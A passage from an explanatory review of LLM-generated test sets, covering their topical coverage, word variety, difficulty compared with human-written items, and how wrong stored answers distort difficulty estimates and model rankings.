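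Drawing more items at random is an inefficient way to fill the gaps. Reaching 95% of the topic pairs takes about 1,700 random draws, and reaching all of them takes about 3,900 on average. Planning the draws works better. A random set of 500 items misses about 21 of the 216 combinations of style and writer, while a planned set of the same size can include them all, along with every other pair of values from difficulty, style, writer, proficiency and length.

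### What the list leaves out

Even if the generated items cover everything on the list, they miss whatever was left off it. The topics that Pombal and colleagues chose lean heavily towards business, culture and places. Of the 500 English items, 158 have a city or country as their topic. Of the 25 places, 20 have a subtopic with "business" in its name, such as "business hub" or "business culture", and the other five have one on finance, start-ups or a particular industry. "Cultural heritage" appears under at least ten topics. Insurance, real estate and telecommunications are each a separate topic.

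By contrast, at least 74 of the 81 topics include no mathematics, even as a subtopic. Programming is barely present. "Software development" is a subtopic of "gaming & software", but it was not sampled for any of the 500 items. Even an item on that subtopic might not involve writing code, because the meta-prompt specifies something open-ended and thought-provoking, which suits a discussion of software better than a request to fix a broken program.

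The lists also vary the subject and tone of a request much more than the kind of work it involves. No attribute value in them covers summarising a supplied report, extracting dates from a contract or correcting someone's essay. Every item is a single message, so the test can't show how a system recovers after misunderstanding the user. None of the measures of variety would reveal these omissions, because a set of 500 very different questions about cities and companies can have high entropy and large distances between its items.

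The omissions may matter less for predicting an overall chat ranking, which this test did fairly well, than for choosing a model for a particular job. A company that wants a programming assistant would learn little from the test. Test writers can find such gaps by comparing their attribute list with one someone else made for another purpose, such as a school syllabus or a help desk's request categories.

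### Models use a narrower range of words than people

Attributes control only what they specify, and the rest depends on the generator's tendencies. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compares human answers to a wide range of questions and tasks with answers from 12 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. One measure is based on how many word sequences an answer shares with the other answers, and a score of 100 means no overlap. The human answers scored 89.15 and the model-written ones 79.60. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

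Length may explain part of this gap. The models' answers were about three times as long, which gives them more opportunities to overlap. Schaffelder and Gatt therefore also tracked how the vocabulary grew with the total amount of text. They fitted the curve

V = K × nᵝ,

where V is the number of different words in a text of n words, and K and β are constants estimated from the data. The human vocabulary grew much faster, so people used more different words in the same amount of text. The difference in meaning was smaller, with an average distance between sentences of 0.971 for people and 0.951 for models.

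These are answers rather than test items, and nobody gave the models attributes to vary them. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics results show that a generated set can match a human-written one in word entropy when the requests differ enough. Without varied requests, a generator will probably use a narrower range of words than people do.

Switching to another generator might not help much if models write alike. Schaffelder and Gatt have some evidence that they do, based on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a given model. A value of 1 means the text is fully predictable. The table shows the median perplexity for two Llama models.

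| Text | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answers | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| Answers from other models of similar size | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Human answers | 7.04 | 5.44 |

Answers from unrelated models were much more predictable to both models than answers from people. Some of the difference may again come from length, since later words in a long answer are easier to predict from the earlier ones. The 12 models also had nearly the same average distance between sentences. This means that each model's sentences varied by a similar amount, but the models could still have been writing about different things.

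### Source documents

Documents supply facts and subjects that the generator might not have chosen. *YourBench* uses them, as does *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, which tested the method on six collections of passages with human-written questions. For each of 100 passages per collection, a generator listed the topics that could make a good question, then wrote one question per topic. Most generators' questions were about as varied in meaning as the human ones. The combined multiple-choice questions of five generators produced a ranking that had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from human-written questions.

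Llama 4 Maverick, the best single generator, also reached 0.97, so mixing generators was no better than using the best one alone. Mixing still protected against choosing a bad generator, since Phi-4 reached only 0.70. We would expect this if the documents provide most of the variety and different generators add little.

The 0.97 comes from a favourable test, because people and models wrote questions about the same passages. It shows that a model can replace the question writer, but not that the passages cover the subject well. Most of the passages also contain general trivia, which is simpler than the technical documents a company or hospital might supply.

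The same study also generated tests from two academic papers, one about robotic prosthetic hands and the other about contamination in language model tests. The two tests ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for open-ended ones. General ability may matter more than knowledge of either subject, or questions made in the same way may measure the same skill whatever the document is about.

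Documents supply material for factual questions, but not for the vague or emotional requests that people send to chatbots. A generator may also go beyond the document. Phi-4 often added irrelevant content that wasn't in the passage, and o4-mini used its own knowledge to extend the passage.

### Real user questions

Questions from real users vary without anyone planning it, and they include subjects that a test writer would not think to list. This may be one reason the Arena's own questions predicted its rankings better than the generated ones did in three of the four languages, though it probably also helped that they came from the same site as the votes.

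The Arena's questions also reflect only the people who use that site, and the translated versions don't show what people writing in Chinese or Korean would ask. The translated versions still gave better results in those languages, which suggests that real users' questions, even in translation, can be more useful than questions generated in the target language. But a new product has no users yet, and an organisation with confidential conversations may be unable to use them in a test.

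A test writer with only a few real questions can still use them to improve the attribute lists. If several users ask for help with spreadsheets, for example, the test writer can add "spreadsheets" as a topic and have the generator write more items about it.

### Personas

A persona is a short description of an imaginary person, such as a retired nurse who enjoys chess. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite items from existing tests of reading, common sense and programming in the voices of 1,200 personas, made by combining 100 basic descriptions with 12 details such as a native language, an age group or a level of education. Another model call checked that the rewritten text still contained the information needed for the right answer.

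The rewriting made the wording more varied, raising the share of distinct word sequences from 0.75 in the original items to 0.84. The scores also changed with the persona. Qwen3 32B's accuracy on common sense fell from 78% for the best quarter of personas to 73% for the worst, and its accuracy on programming fell from 18% to 12%. Truong and colleagues report average gaps of 20, 11 and 28 "percentage points" on the three tests, but these appear to be relative changes, since the drop from 18% to 12% is only 6 points.

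The ranking of the ten models changed only slightly, partly because they differed widely in ability. In a simulation with a public ranking of programming models, one model moved by as many as 19 places when its score changed with the personas. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the simulation kept all the other scores fixed. In the real results, personas that lowered one model's programming score tended to lower the others' too (correlation 0.44), and a drop that all models share doesn't change their order.

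Personas are therefore more useful for finding out which users a system serves badly than for improving an overall ranking. Of the 14 personas that scored low on all three tests, nine were people who hadn't finished high school. However, Truong and colleagues stress that the personas don't represent how real groups write. The results show how systems respond to a model's idea of a person with little schooling, which may be a stereotype.

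Rewriting also leaves the questions unchanged, so a reading test with 1,200 voices still covers only its original subjects. The voices are tidier than real ones because the instructions required correct grammar and common American vocabulary, which rules out the misspellings, dialect and half-finished sentences that some users type.

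## Are generated items as hard as human-written ones?

A varied test set can still be too easy. To compare generated items with human-written ones, Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two reading tests from Wikipedia passages in the original sets. Most systems scored higher on the generated items, although the largest gaps probably overstate the difference in difficulty. In some other studies, generated items were about as hard as human-written ones, or harder.

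### Recreating two reading tests

One of the tests, CondaQA, covers negation. Each question must be about what follows from a negated statement in the passage, not a fact the passage states outright. The other, DROP, covers quantities, and its questions require steps such as counting, sorting or subtracting.

Both tests also come with edited versions of their items. In CondaQA, people rewrote each passage in three ways: paraphrasing the negation, changing what it applied to, and removing it. In DROP, one kind of edit adds a step of reasoning to the question.

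Gill and colleagues first prompted the model with the instructions given to CondaQA's human writers, but at most a quarter of the resulting questions were valid, meaning that they followed the original guidelines. They then wrote a prompt that has the model identify what the passage negates, reverse the negation, consider what would follow, and then write a question.

Filtering helped more than the new prompt did. GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, and further model calls checked the questions. For CondaQA, the checks rejected questions that missed the negation, asked for a stated fact, had no suitable answer or gave the negation away. The first question to pass every check went into the set.

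One author judged 16 questions after each change to the prompt. Validity reached 81% for CondaQA and 100% for DROP, then fell to 72.8% and 88.7% in final samples of more than 100 questions. Some drop was likely, because a prompt chosen for the best score on only 16 questions may have scored well partly by chance. Prompting advice also transferred poorly between the tests. Examples of different kinds of reasoning raised validity from 44% to 75% for DROP but lowered it from 81% to 38% for CondaQA.

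Two questions about the star Sigma Octantis show how a valid item can still be easy. According to the passage, the star is more than one degree from the south celestial pole and barely visible on a clear night. The human-written question is whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night, which draws on both facts. The generated question is whether navigators could rely on it under cloudy skies or near city lights. It concerns the negation, but anyone who knows that clouds hide stars can answer it without the passage.

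Generating questions cost far less than paying people to write them, but checking the generated ones took a lot of work and money. The same author read 421 questions and 926 edits. The researchers also paid 59 people $1,744 for 1,242 answers, to find out which generated questions had a clear answer.

### Researchers slightly preferred the generated questions

Sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students compared generated and human-written items on the same passages. They chose the item that better followed the guidelines, or called a tie. In 31 CondaQA comparisons, they chose the generated question 11 times and the human-written one 10 times. In 32 DROP comparisons, they chose the generated question 8 times and the human-written one 6 times, and the remaining comparisons in both sets were ties.

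The lead is much larger, at 8 to 3 and 7 to 1, among the generated questions that both the participant and the study's author considered valid. But this comparison leaves out poor generated questions while keeping poor human-written ones. For DROP edits that add a reasoning step, participants preferred the human-written version 11 times and the generated one 6 times.

The participants accepted only 58% of the human-written CondaQA questions and 78% of the human-written DROP questions as valid, slightly less than for the generated ones (65% and 81%). However, they judged only whether the questions followed the guidelines, not how difficult they were.

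### Scores on the two versions

Gill and colleagues compared difficulty by testing five systems on the human-written and generated versions of CondaQA and DROP. They used only generated questions that one author had judged valid and that at least two of three people had answered the same way. CondaQA scores are the percentage of correct answers, while DROP scores give partial credit for answers that share some words with the reference answer.

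| System | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every system scored higher on the generated questions. Llama 3.3 was a partial exception on a stricter CondaQA measure, which requires a right answer for the original passage and all three edits. It succeeded on 51.2% of the human-written groups but only 36.4% of the generated ones. This gap seems to depend on showing the systems all four versions of a passage in one chat. With a separate chat for each version, Llama scored about 28% on the human-written groups and 27% on the generated ones.

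Both versions ranked the five systems in the same order on DROP, but GPT-4o moved from last place to first on CondaQA. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even just for comparing models.

The CondaQA sample is too small to show whether generated questions are as hard as human-written ones. It had only 59 generated questions, so each was worth 1.7 points, and the standard error of a score is about 5 points. With separate chats, Qwen instead moved from last to first, but only two questions separated the best system from the worst on the generated set, so these rankings are mostly noise. The difference in difficulty is still uncertain but more believable, since the average gap was about 7 points in one procedure and 9 in the other.

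### The human-written DROP sample was unusually hard

The gaps on DROP are larger, at 17 to 24 points, but they depend on which human-written questions are used. Gill and colleagues used questions for which people had also written a version with an extra reasoning step, and these were much harder than DROP questions in general. The table also includes scores from larger samples. GPT-4o's sample is 1,000 questions from the original test, and the sample for the other two systems is the questions on which DROP's full set of edits was based.

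| System | Small human sample | Larger human sample | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 83.1 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 84.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 70.9 | 74.6 |

The gap shrinks to between 2 and 7 points when measured against the larger samples. That comparison is also imperfect, because the larger samples use other passages, some of which may be easier. But it suggests that a difference of 20 points or more is due to the small sample. CondaQA doesn't have this problem, since the two systems tested on a larger human-written set scored about the same on it as on the smaller one.

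Two other differences in procedure favoured higher scores on the generated sets. The people who wrote DROP had to find questions that BiDAF, an older reading model, couldn't answer, but GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. The study also describes a three-person agreement check only for the generated questions. This check removes ambiguous questions, which tend to lower scores, and some human-written questions could have failed it. For example, one published DROP question asks how many yards a quarterback completed, but the passage gives distances only for his touchdown passes.

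### Why valid items may be simpler

Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated items are easier partly because they follow the guidelines so closely. The human writers interpreted the rules more loosely and sometimes added flair, which could make an item less faithful to the guidelines but harder to answer. In CondaQA, the human-written questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18.

A generated question can satisfy a rule and still be easier than a human-written one, as two questions about an American football game suggest. The human-written question asks how many yards longer the last touchdown was than the first, so a system has to put the touchdowns in order and subtract. The generated question asks how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored. It counts as reasoning about quantities, but a system can answer it without counting because the passage calls his last touchdown "his second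 of the game".

The prompting method may also have contributed. It breaks a hard writing task into easy steps, and Gill and colleagues wonder whether this made the questions more valid but easier. They had adjusted their prompts only for validity, and making the questions harder would have required another round of prompts, human answers and model runs. The study therefore doesn't show how hard a question GPT-4 Turbo could write if prompted for difficulty from the start. It also covers only two tests and one generator from April 2024.

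### MMLU-style questions that were harder

*YourBench* reports the opposite result. Its generated versions of seven MMLU subjects ranked eight models as the originals did, but the models scored lower on the generated versions, averaging 64.7% instead of 73.1%. These averages, and those in the table, are recalculated from the published scores.

| Subject | Original questions | Generated questions |
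|---|---|---|
| Social science | 83.4 | 47.7 |
| World religions | 81.1 | 52.7 |
| Astronomy | 75.3 | 66.7 |
| International law | 79.4 | 77.2 |
| Nutrition | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Virology | 51.4 | 57.8 |
| Anatomy | 65.6 | 73.2 |

The whole difference in difficulty comes from social science and world religions. In the other five subjects together, the generated questions were slightly easier (70.5% correct, against 69.4% for the human-written ones), and seven of the eight models scored higher on the generated questions in anatomy and virology. So it would be misleading to say the method generally produces harder questions.

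Differences in the task explain part of the contrast with CondaQA and DROP. In those tests, the system can read the passage, so a hard question has to require careful reading or reasoning. In the MMLU-style tests, the system answers from memory, so a generator with a Wikipedia page can write a hard question just by choosing an obscure detail.

The source text probably matters for the same reason. With only a few Wikipedia pages per subject, one page full of dates and minor names could make a whole subject hard, and a basic introduction could make it easy. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025), a later version of the study of document-based questions described earlier, compared generated and human-written questions about the same passages. Most of the difference in difficulty disappeared, and the systems, again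 answering from memory, scored slightly higher on the generated multiple-choice questions.

That comparison is weaker because a model reworded most of the human-written questions to make sense without the passage and added wrong options where they were missing. The two sets may therefore be more alike than purely human and purely generated sets would be. The comparison does show that long questions aren't necessarily hard. The generated questions were mostly longer and more complicated than the originals, but asking for difficult questions in the prompt didn't guarantee that they would be difficult. One published example almost copies a sentence about a French naval defence in 1757 and asks for the year.

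Wrong answer keys and faulty questions could also have lowered the MMLU-style scores. Human raters found about 15% of *YourBench* questions invalid, though those questions came from other documents. If 15% of the social science questions were unanswerable and the models guessed among four options on those, the average would fall from 83% to about 75%, so faults at that rate can't alone explain the observed 48%.

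The scores suggest that many of these questions were difficult for the wrong reason. On the original world religions questions, Qwen2.5 72B beat the much smaller Qwen1 7B by 20 points, but on the generated ones it led by only 8. If the generated questions required more knowledge or better reasoning, the stronger model should keep more of its lead. Questions with wrong answers, or about details that neither model remembers, would push both towards guessing. Someone would have to read the questions to tell these causes apart.

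### What happened when pupils took the test

Studies with human test takers can measure how hard an item is for the people it is meant for. *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, by Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues, reports such a study done for the IEA, which runs TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. GPT-4o wrote 96 items in Polish, and the researchers mixed them with 96 real TIMSS items. In autumn 2024, 1,201 fourth-grade pupils in southern Poland each answered some of the items.

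The researchers removed duplicate and incorrect generated items and edited the rest only to correct obvious mistakes. They then measured difficulty with item response theory, on a scale where 0 suits an average pupil. They counted items below −2 as too easy and items above 2 as too hard, and chose these limits because few recent TIMSS items had fallen outside them.

| Items | Number analysed | Too easy | Too hard |
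|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, TIMSS | 47 | 1 | 1 |
| Mathematics, generated | 48 | 9 | 5 |
| Science, TIMSS | 48 | 3 | 0 |
| Science, generated | 48 | 5 | 13 |

A third of the generated items were outside the difficulty range, compared with about one in twenty TIMSS items. Some were too easy and others too hard, depending on the subject and format, so averaging all the items together would have hidden both problems. Seven of the nine mathematics items that were too easy were multiple-choice, while nine of the 13 science items that were too hard required a written answer. Experts had noticed in an earlier review that some generated items covered material from the first three grades and others used ideas beyond the fourth-grade programme.

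Asking for harder items didn't reliably produce them. The researchers had found one batch too simple, so they added an instruction to make items "challenging", or "a bit challenging" for mathematics. In mathematics, more of the new items were too hard, but more were also too easy. In science, five of the 16 new items were too hard, compared with seven in the batch without the instruction.

Some of the extreme values may come from faulty items. On four generated items, stronger pupils did worse than weaker ones, which didn't happen with any TIMSS item, and the statistical model can't estimate difficulty well for such items. Overall, though, the generated items measured nearly the same abilities as the originals, with correlations of 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science. Their main problem was that their difficulty was poorly matched to the target group. Muszyński and colleagues also note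 that they compared largely unedited drafts with some of the most thoroughly tested school items in the world.

Results from medical exams are mixed. Riehm, Nanji and colleagues (2026) combined three studies in *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* and found no significant difference in difficulty between items from ChatGPT 3.5 and human-written items. But the estimate was very imprecise, and the percentage of students who answered correctly could have been anywhere from 8 points lower to 20 points higher on the generated items. None of the studies they found gave students both GPT-4 items and human-written ones.

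Other exam studies had mixed results. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, test takers found the generated items significantly easier. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, students answered 79% of the generated items correctly and 81% of those written by teaching staff, but there were only about 15 items of each kind. The generator was a customised version of ChatGPT with access to lecture slides and old exam questions, which may have helped it match the usual difficulty.

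Equally hard items aren't always equally useful. *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* compares human-edited generated items with items written by medical educators. Candidates answered 64% of the generated items and 70% of the educators' items correctly, a difference that could easily be chance. But the generated items did less to separate strong candidates from weak ones. Success on a generated item had an average correlation of 0.09 with success on the rest of the test, compared with 0.18 for an educator's item.

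### Newer generators

Generators have improved greatly since GPT-4 Turbo, but the CondaQA and DROP results still influence how people view generated tests. *SHELF* (2026), which introduces a machine-written test set for library and catalogue tasks, treats those results as a direct warning.

A more capable generator may be able to use more obscure facts and build longer problems, but it may also misjudge how hard items are for others. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models estimated the difficulty of items from a large reading and writing test. GPT 5.4 in particular tended to underestimate it, possibly because the items were easy for GPT 5.4. Such misjudgments are a problem for school exams, but they matter less when the systems under test are as capable as the generator, because the same items may be easy or hard for both.

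Difficulty also changes as the systems improve, so test sets become saturated. The same happened to the training questions generated for Beam, a model trained on search tasks. Its developers generated each question by starting from a Wikipedia subject and adding clues until only that answer fitted. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), these questions were useful early in development but largely too easy by the end of training, even though the developers had filtered them for difficulty. The report doesn't compare them with human-written questions.

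## Can generators control difficulty and correctness at scale?

Asking for "hard" items in the meta-prompt has little effect on how hard they turn out to be. Measuring difficulty and feeding the results back to the generator works much better, but it also selects faulty items, because any program that counts errors will rate an item with a wrong stored answer as hard.

### Requested and measured difficulty

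Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write items at four levels, from elementary school to professional. They measured each item's difficulty as the share of 21 models that got it wrong. In language understanding, the Spearman correlation between requested and measured difficulty was 0.037, which is practically zero. When the generator rated its finished items, the correlation was still only 0.089.

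It rose to 0.415 when the generator answered its own questions. GPT-4o mini attempted each question several times, and the researchers estimated difficulty as the share of attempts that disagreed with the stored answer. Failing a question is direct evidence that it is hard for at least one model, while a rating requires the model to recognise difficulty from the text.

Wrong stored answers could inflate this correlation, since the generator's attempts and the 21 models' replies would both tend to differ from them. But in mathematics, where Yuan and colleagues had corrected most of the stored answers, the method still raised the correlation from 0.202 to 0.424.

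Human difficulty labels aren't much better than the levels requested in a plain prompt at predicting what models find hard. The human-assigned levels in MATH had a correlation of 0.178 with the models' error rates, compared with 0.115 for the requested levels.

Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, had GPT-4o write 385 hard programming problems based on 21 titles from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. They removed any comments about difficulty, then had GPT-4o label each problem as easy, medium or hard. It labelled 384 medium and one hard.

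No people or models tried to solve the generated problems, so this doesn't prove that they were only moderately hard. GPT-4o's difficulty labels also seem unreliable. It labelled 83% of LeetCode's real hard problems as easy, which would make the generated problems harder than the real ones.

Newer models also have trouble predicting difficulty. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of items from the results of thousands of models, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 predict it from the text and ten examples. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, Gemini's predictions explained 35% of the variation in difficulty and Claude's explained 4%. On logic puzzles the figures were 14% and 4%. On a test of common sense, Gemini's predictions were worse than guessing the average difficulty for every item.

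Specific instructions work better. Cui and colleagues had a model edit items to change one named source of difficulty, such as the number of things to keep track of. For example, the model added a fourth kind of clothing to a problem about the cost of three kinds to make it harder, and removed one dog from a problem about four dogs' exercise to make it easier. Edits meant to make arithmetic problems harder lowered average accuracy from 45% to 30%, and edits meant to make them easier raised it from 26% to 58%.

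The easier versions are stronger evidence than the harder ones, because accuracy would also fall if an edit accidentally made the stored answer wrong. The models tested were all fairly small, with under 30 billion parameters, and adding a fourth kind of clothing might not lower a leading model's accuracy. Still, a meta-prompt that specifies what should make an item hard will probably control difficulty better than one that just asks for a hard item.

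### How BenchMaker writes an item

Yuan and colleagues' BenchMaker starts from a short description of the test, such as algebra questions with exactly one correct answer. The generator first lists attributes and *difficulty strategies*. Each strategy is a scale for one source of difficulty, such as how many reasoning steps a question takes (from one to more than six) or how familiar its topic is.

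For each new item, a program selects some attributes and strategies and adds eight of the hardest existing items as examples. The model is prompted to write an item that is harder than the examples and different from them. The strategies also become more demanding as the set grows.

If the same eight examples appeared every time, the new items would start to resemble them. The program therefore multiplies each item's estimated difficulty by

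0.9^(t/8),

where t is the number of times the item has already been an example. An item with an estimated difficulty of 0.8 counts as 0.72 after eight uses and 0.65 after 16. The program takes the 16 items with the highest adjusted values and picks eight of them at random.

The generator then drafts a question, works out the answer and checks that it is correct and unique. If it finds a mistake or isn't sure, it starts again. Yuan and colleagues call this *stepwise self-correction*. They had also tried having the generator review each item only after finishing it, which helped a little in mathematics and hardly at all in language understanding. The generator writes five candidates using stepwise self-correction, and the program keeps the one whose word statistics differ most from those of the examples.

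Finally, the generator answers the question several times, which gives the difficulty estimate described above. If its most common answer differs from the stored one, it compares the two solutions and chooses one, or rejects the item if neither is right. The conflict shows which items need a closer look, and comparing two solutions tends to be more reliable than judging one alone.

### Wrong answers can pass for difficulty

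Yuan and colleagues added these methods one at a time in mathematics. The table shows a label correctness score and the 21 models' average error rate on the hardest items.

| Methods in use | Label correctness score | Error rate on hardest items |
|---|---|---|
| Variety methods only | 0.660 | 0.548 |
| Adding stepwise self-correction | 0.928 | 0.481 |
| Adding comparison of conflicting solutions | 0.987 | 0.434 |
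| Adding the hardest items as examples | 0.971 | 0.601 |
| Adding difficulty strategies | 0.922 | 0.650 |
| MATH, for comparison | 1.000 | 0.652 |

A model judge, o3-mini, scored label correctness. Yuan and colleagues corrected the score for the judge's tendency to give items lower scores when its analysis was long, then set the score for MATH to 1. A score of 0.987 therefore means the answers are almost as reliable as those in MATH, not that 98.7% are right.

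As the answers improved, the items seemed to become easier, with the error rate falling from 0.548 to 0.434. Correcting wrong stored answers can have this effect even if the questions stay the same. Suppose a strong system can answer 80% of a 100-question test and a weak one 40%. If 30 stored answers are wrong, the strong system gets 56 of the other 70 right and the weak one gets 28. If each also matches three of the wrong answers by chance, they score 59% and 31%.

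| Version of the test | Strong system | Weak system | Average error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 wrong stored answers | 59 | 31 | 55% | 28 |
| Same questions, answers corrected | 80 | 40 | 40% | 40 |
| Harder questions, correct answers | 65 | 25 | 55% | 40 |

The first and third versions appear equally hard, but the wrong answers in the first shrink the gap between the systems. In the real experiment too, the correlation with MATH rose as the answers improved, even though the error rate fell.

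Wrong answers may not explain the whole fall. Stepwise self-correction makes the generator start again when it is unsure of an answer, which probably favours questions that are easy for it. Some of the rejected drafts may have been hard questions with correct answers.

The two difficulty methods then raised the error rate to 0.650, about the same as for the hardest MATH items. But the label correctness score fell from 0.987 to 0.922, so some of the increase may again come from wrong stored answers. Judging by the earlier stages, this drop would account for only about 2 of the 22 points. The share could be higher if the wrong stored answers are concentrated in the hardest items, which is likely when a program selects items by how often models disagree with the stored answer.

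Human-written sets have the same problem on a smaller scale. Cui and colleagues looked for features that make GSM8K problems harder for models. Only about 1% of the items they tested had a faulty stored answer, but this feature had the largest effect of their five main features, nearly twice that of having to work out a rate or percentage. The estimate is rough because it comes from very few items.

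Some flaws are easier to see by reading the items. A sample item printed by Yuan and colleagues describes a building with balconies shown "in the accompanying diagram", but there is no diagram. It defines each balcony's area by the function 3x² + 2x + 1 between 0 and 2, and asks for the probability that a random balcony is larger than 8 square metres. The stored answer is 1.0, which is correct if each balcony's area is the area under the curve, 14 square metres. A reader who takes the function itself as the area at a random x gets about 0.38 and would choose the option 0.4. Systems may well fail this item for reasons that have little to do with their mathematical ability.

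### Searching for topics that models fail

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) searches for hard topics instead of making each item harder. Its generator, GPT-4 Turbo, proposes five topics at a time and writes about 50 questions on each. A weaker model answers them, and its accuracy on each topic goes into the next prompt so that the generator can propose topics more like those with low accuracy. After eight rounds, a program selects the best topic and the generator writes a few hundred questions on it. To exclude trivia, a topic in history, economics or science is eligible only if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.

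The generator also receives information that the systems under test lack. For factual questions, it reads relevant Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, it writes Python code that calculates the answer, while the systems under test must answer without running code. The generator can therefore write questions it couldn't answer unaided.

The table shows the lowest error rate of any system tested. The middle column comes from a version that requests difficult topics but gives no feedback on accuracy.

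| Subject | Human-written tests | Without feedback | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10% | 26% | 44% |
| Economics | 6% | 21% | 32% |
| Science | 40% | 14% | 48% |
| Mathematics | 39% | – | 51% |
| Several languages | 61% | – | 11% |

Li and colleagues state that difficulty improved in every subject, but the last row shows the opposite, unless its two figures were swapped. Feedback made a clear difference in the three subjects with complete figures.

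Giving the generator access to Wikipedia affected scores even more. When it wrote economics questions without Wikipedia, the best systems answered all of them correctly and the median system answered 95% correctly. With Wikipedia, the best system answered 68% correctly.

Human checks found wrong answers in about 5% of the items overall, ranging from 3% in mathematics and economics to 7% in history. In economics, wrong answers can therefore account for only about three of the 32 points. Not all of the remaining difficulty is useful, though. One science question, "What is the 13C / 12C ratio of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal?", is both obscure and badly worded.

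AutoBencher's items also aren't meant to reproduce the usual ranking. The program selects a topic by the formula

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation.

Difficulty is the best system's error rate, and separation is the average distance of the systems' accuracies from their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the actual accuracies and those predicted from existing tests, so unexpected rankings score higher. On Fordism, a topic in economic history, Gemini Pro came 16th out of 17 systems, although it averaged sixth on the human-written economics tests. Such a result is useful for finding a system's weak points, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know which system is best overall.

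BenchMaker has the opposite aim. Its scores closely match those of human-written tests in the three tasks described earlier and in creative writing, where the correlation was 0.972.

A model can also use feedback to set a test's adjustable parameters. In *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025), a generator model proposes parameter values, a target model takes the resulting test, and the target's performance is added to the generator's next prompt. As with AutoBencher, the generator doesn't have to predict what will be hard.

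### How label errors affect close comparisons

Yuan and colleagues also read 80 randomly chosen BenchMaker items themselves. They found three with wrong answers and three with confusing questions, so 7.5% had a problem. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 3.5% to 15%.

They give a formula for the effect on scores. If a share K of the stored answers is wrong, a system that answers a share θ of the sound items correctly will have an expected score of

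(1 − K)θ + Kp,

where p is the chance that it matches a wrong stored answer. If all six faulty items are counted as wrong answers, K is 0.075, and a system that is always right can score only 92.5%. A system that gets 98% of the sound items right and never matches a wrong answer scores 90.7%. About four fifths of its lost points come from the test's errors, so the test says little about what this system still gets wrong.

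For two systems A and B, the expected difference in scores is

(1 − K)(θ_A − θ_B) + K(p_A − p_B).

If both match wrong answers equally often, the second term disappears. A true lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.85 when K is 0.075, and to 1.4 when K is 0.3. The number of items needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so the first case takes about 17% more items and the second about twice as many.

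Label errors can weaken the statistical significance of a ranking, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that they don't affect it. Even if both systems match the wrong labels at the same rate p, as the paper assumes, the errors shrink the better system's lead. The rates will differ if one system shares the generator's mistakes. If K, the share of wrong labels, is 0.075, A's lead of 2 points disappears when B matches the wrong labels about 25 percentage points more often than A does.

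### Checking answers the generator can't solve

Having the generator answer its own question several times and taking the majority answer works only if the generator is usually right. Suppose it answers five times, the attempts are independent, and all its wrong attempts give the same answer. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right 99% of the time. That falls to 84% when each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, and to 32% when each has a 40% chance. If the generator consistently makes the same mistake, repeating the attempt makes the wrong answer look more certain.

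If the stored answer and the majority answer are wrong in the same way, BenchMaker finds no conflict and doesn't compare solutions. This affects the hardest items most, so the checks tend to remove errors from easier items and leave them in difficult ones.

A check that doesn't depend on the generator's ability avoids this. A source document can confirm a factual answer, and running code can confirm a calculation, although the code may solve a different problem from the one asked. *BeyondBench* (2025) uses programs to generate puzzles such as sudoku, and constraint solvers to list every valid solution. The list shows whether the answer is unique and prevents a system from losing points for a valid alternative.

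Formal proof gives a stronger check on correctness, because a proof checker verifies each logical step mechanically. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that people can't inspect a very long model-written proof, so they would still have to trust the model. This objection is too strong, because the checker verifies the proof whatever its length and whoever wrote it. People have to check only that the formal statement matches the question. The paper's more persuasive objections are that the formal statement may itself be wrong and that many tasks can't easily be put in formal terms.

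For questions without such checks, Marro and colleagues have models look for specific errors in each other's answers. It is often easier to confirm that one step of a long solution is wrong than that the whole solution is right. In their experiment, eight models each wrote a question and answer for 44 areas of mathematics. A question counted only if its answer survived criticism from all the other models and nobody showed that the question was unclear. Model judges decided the disputed claims on which they all agreed, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided the rest.

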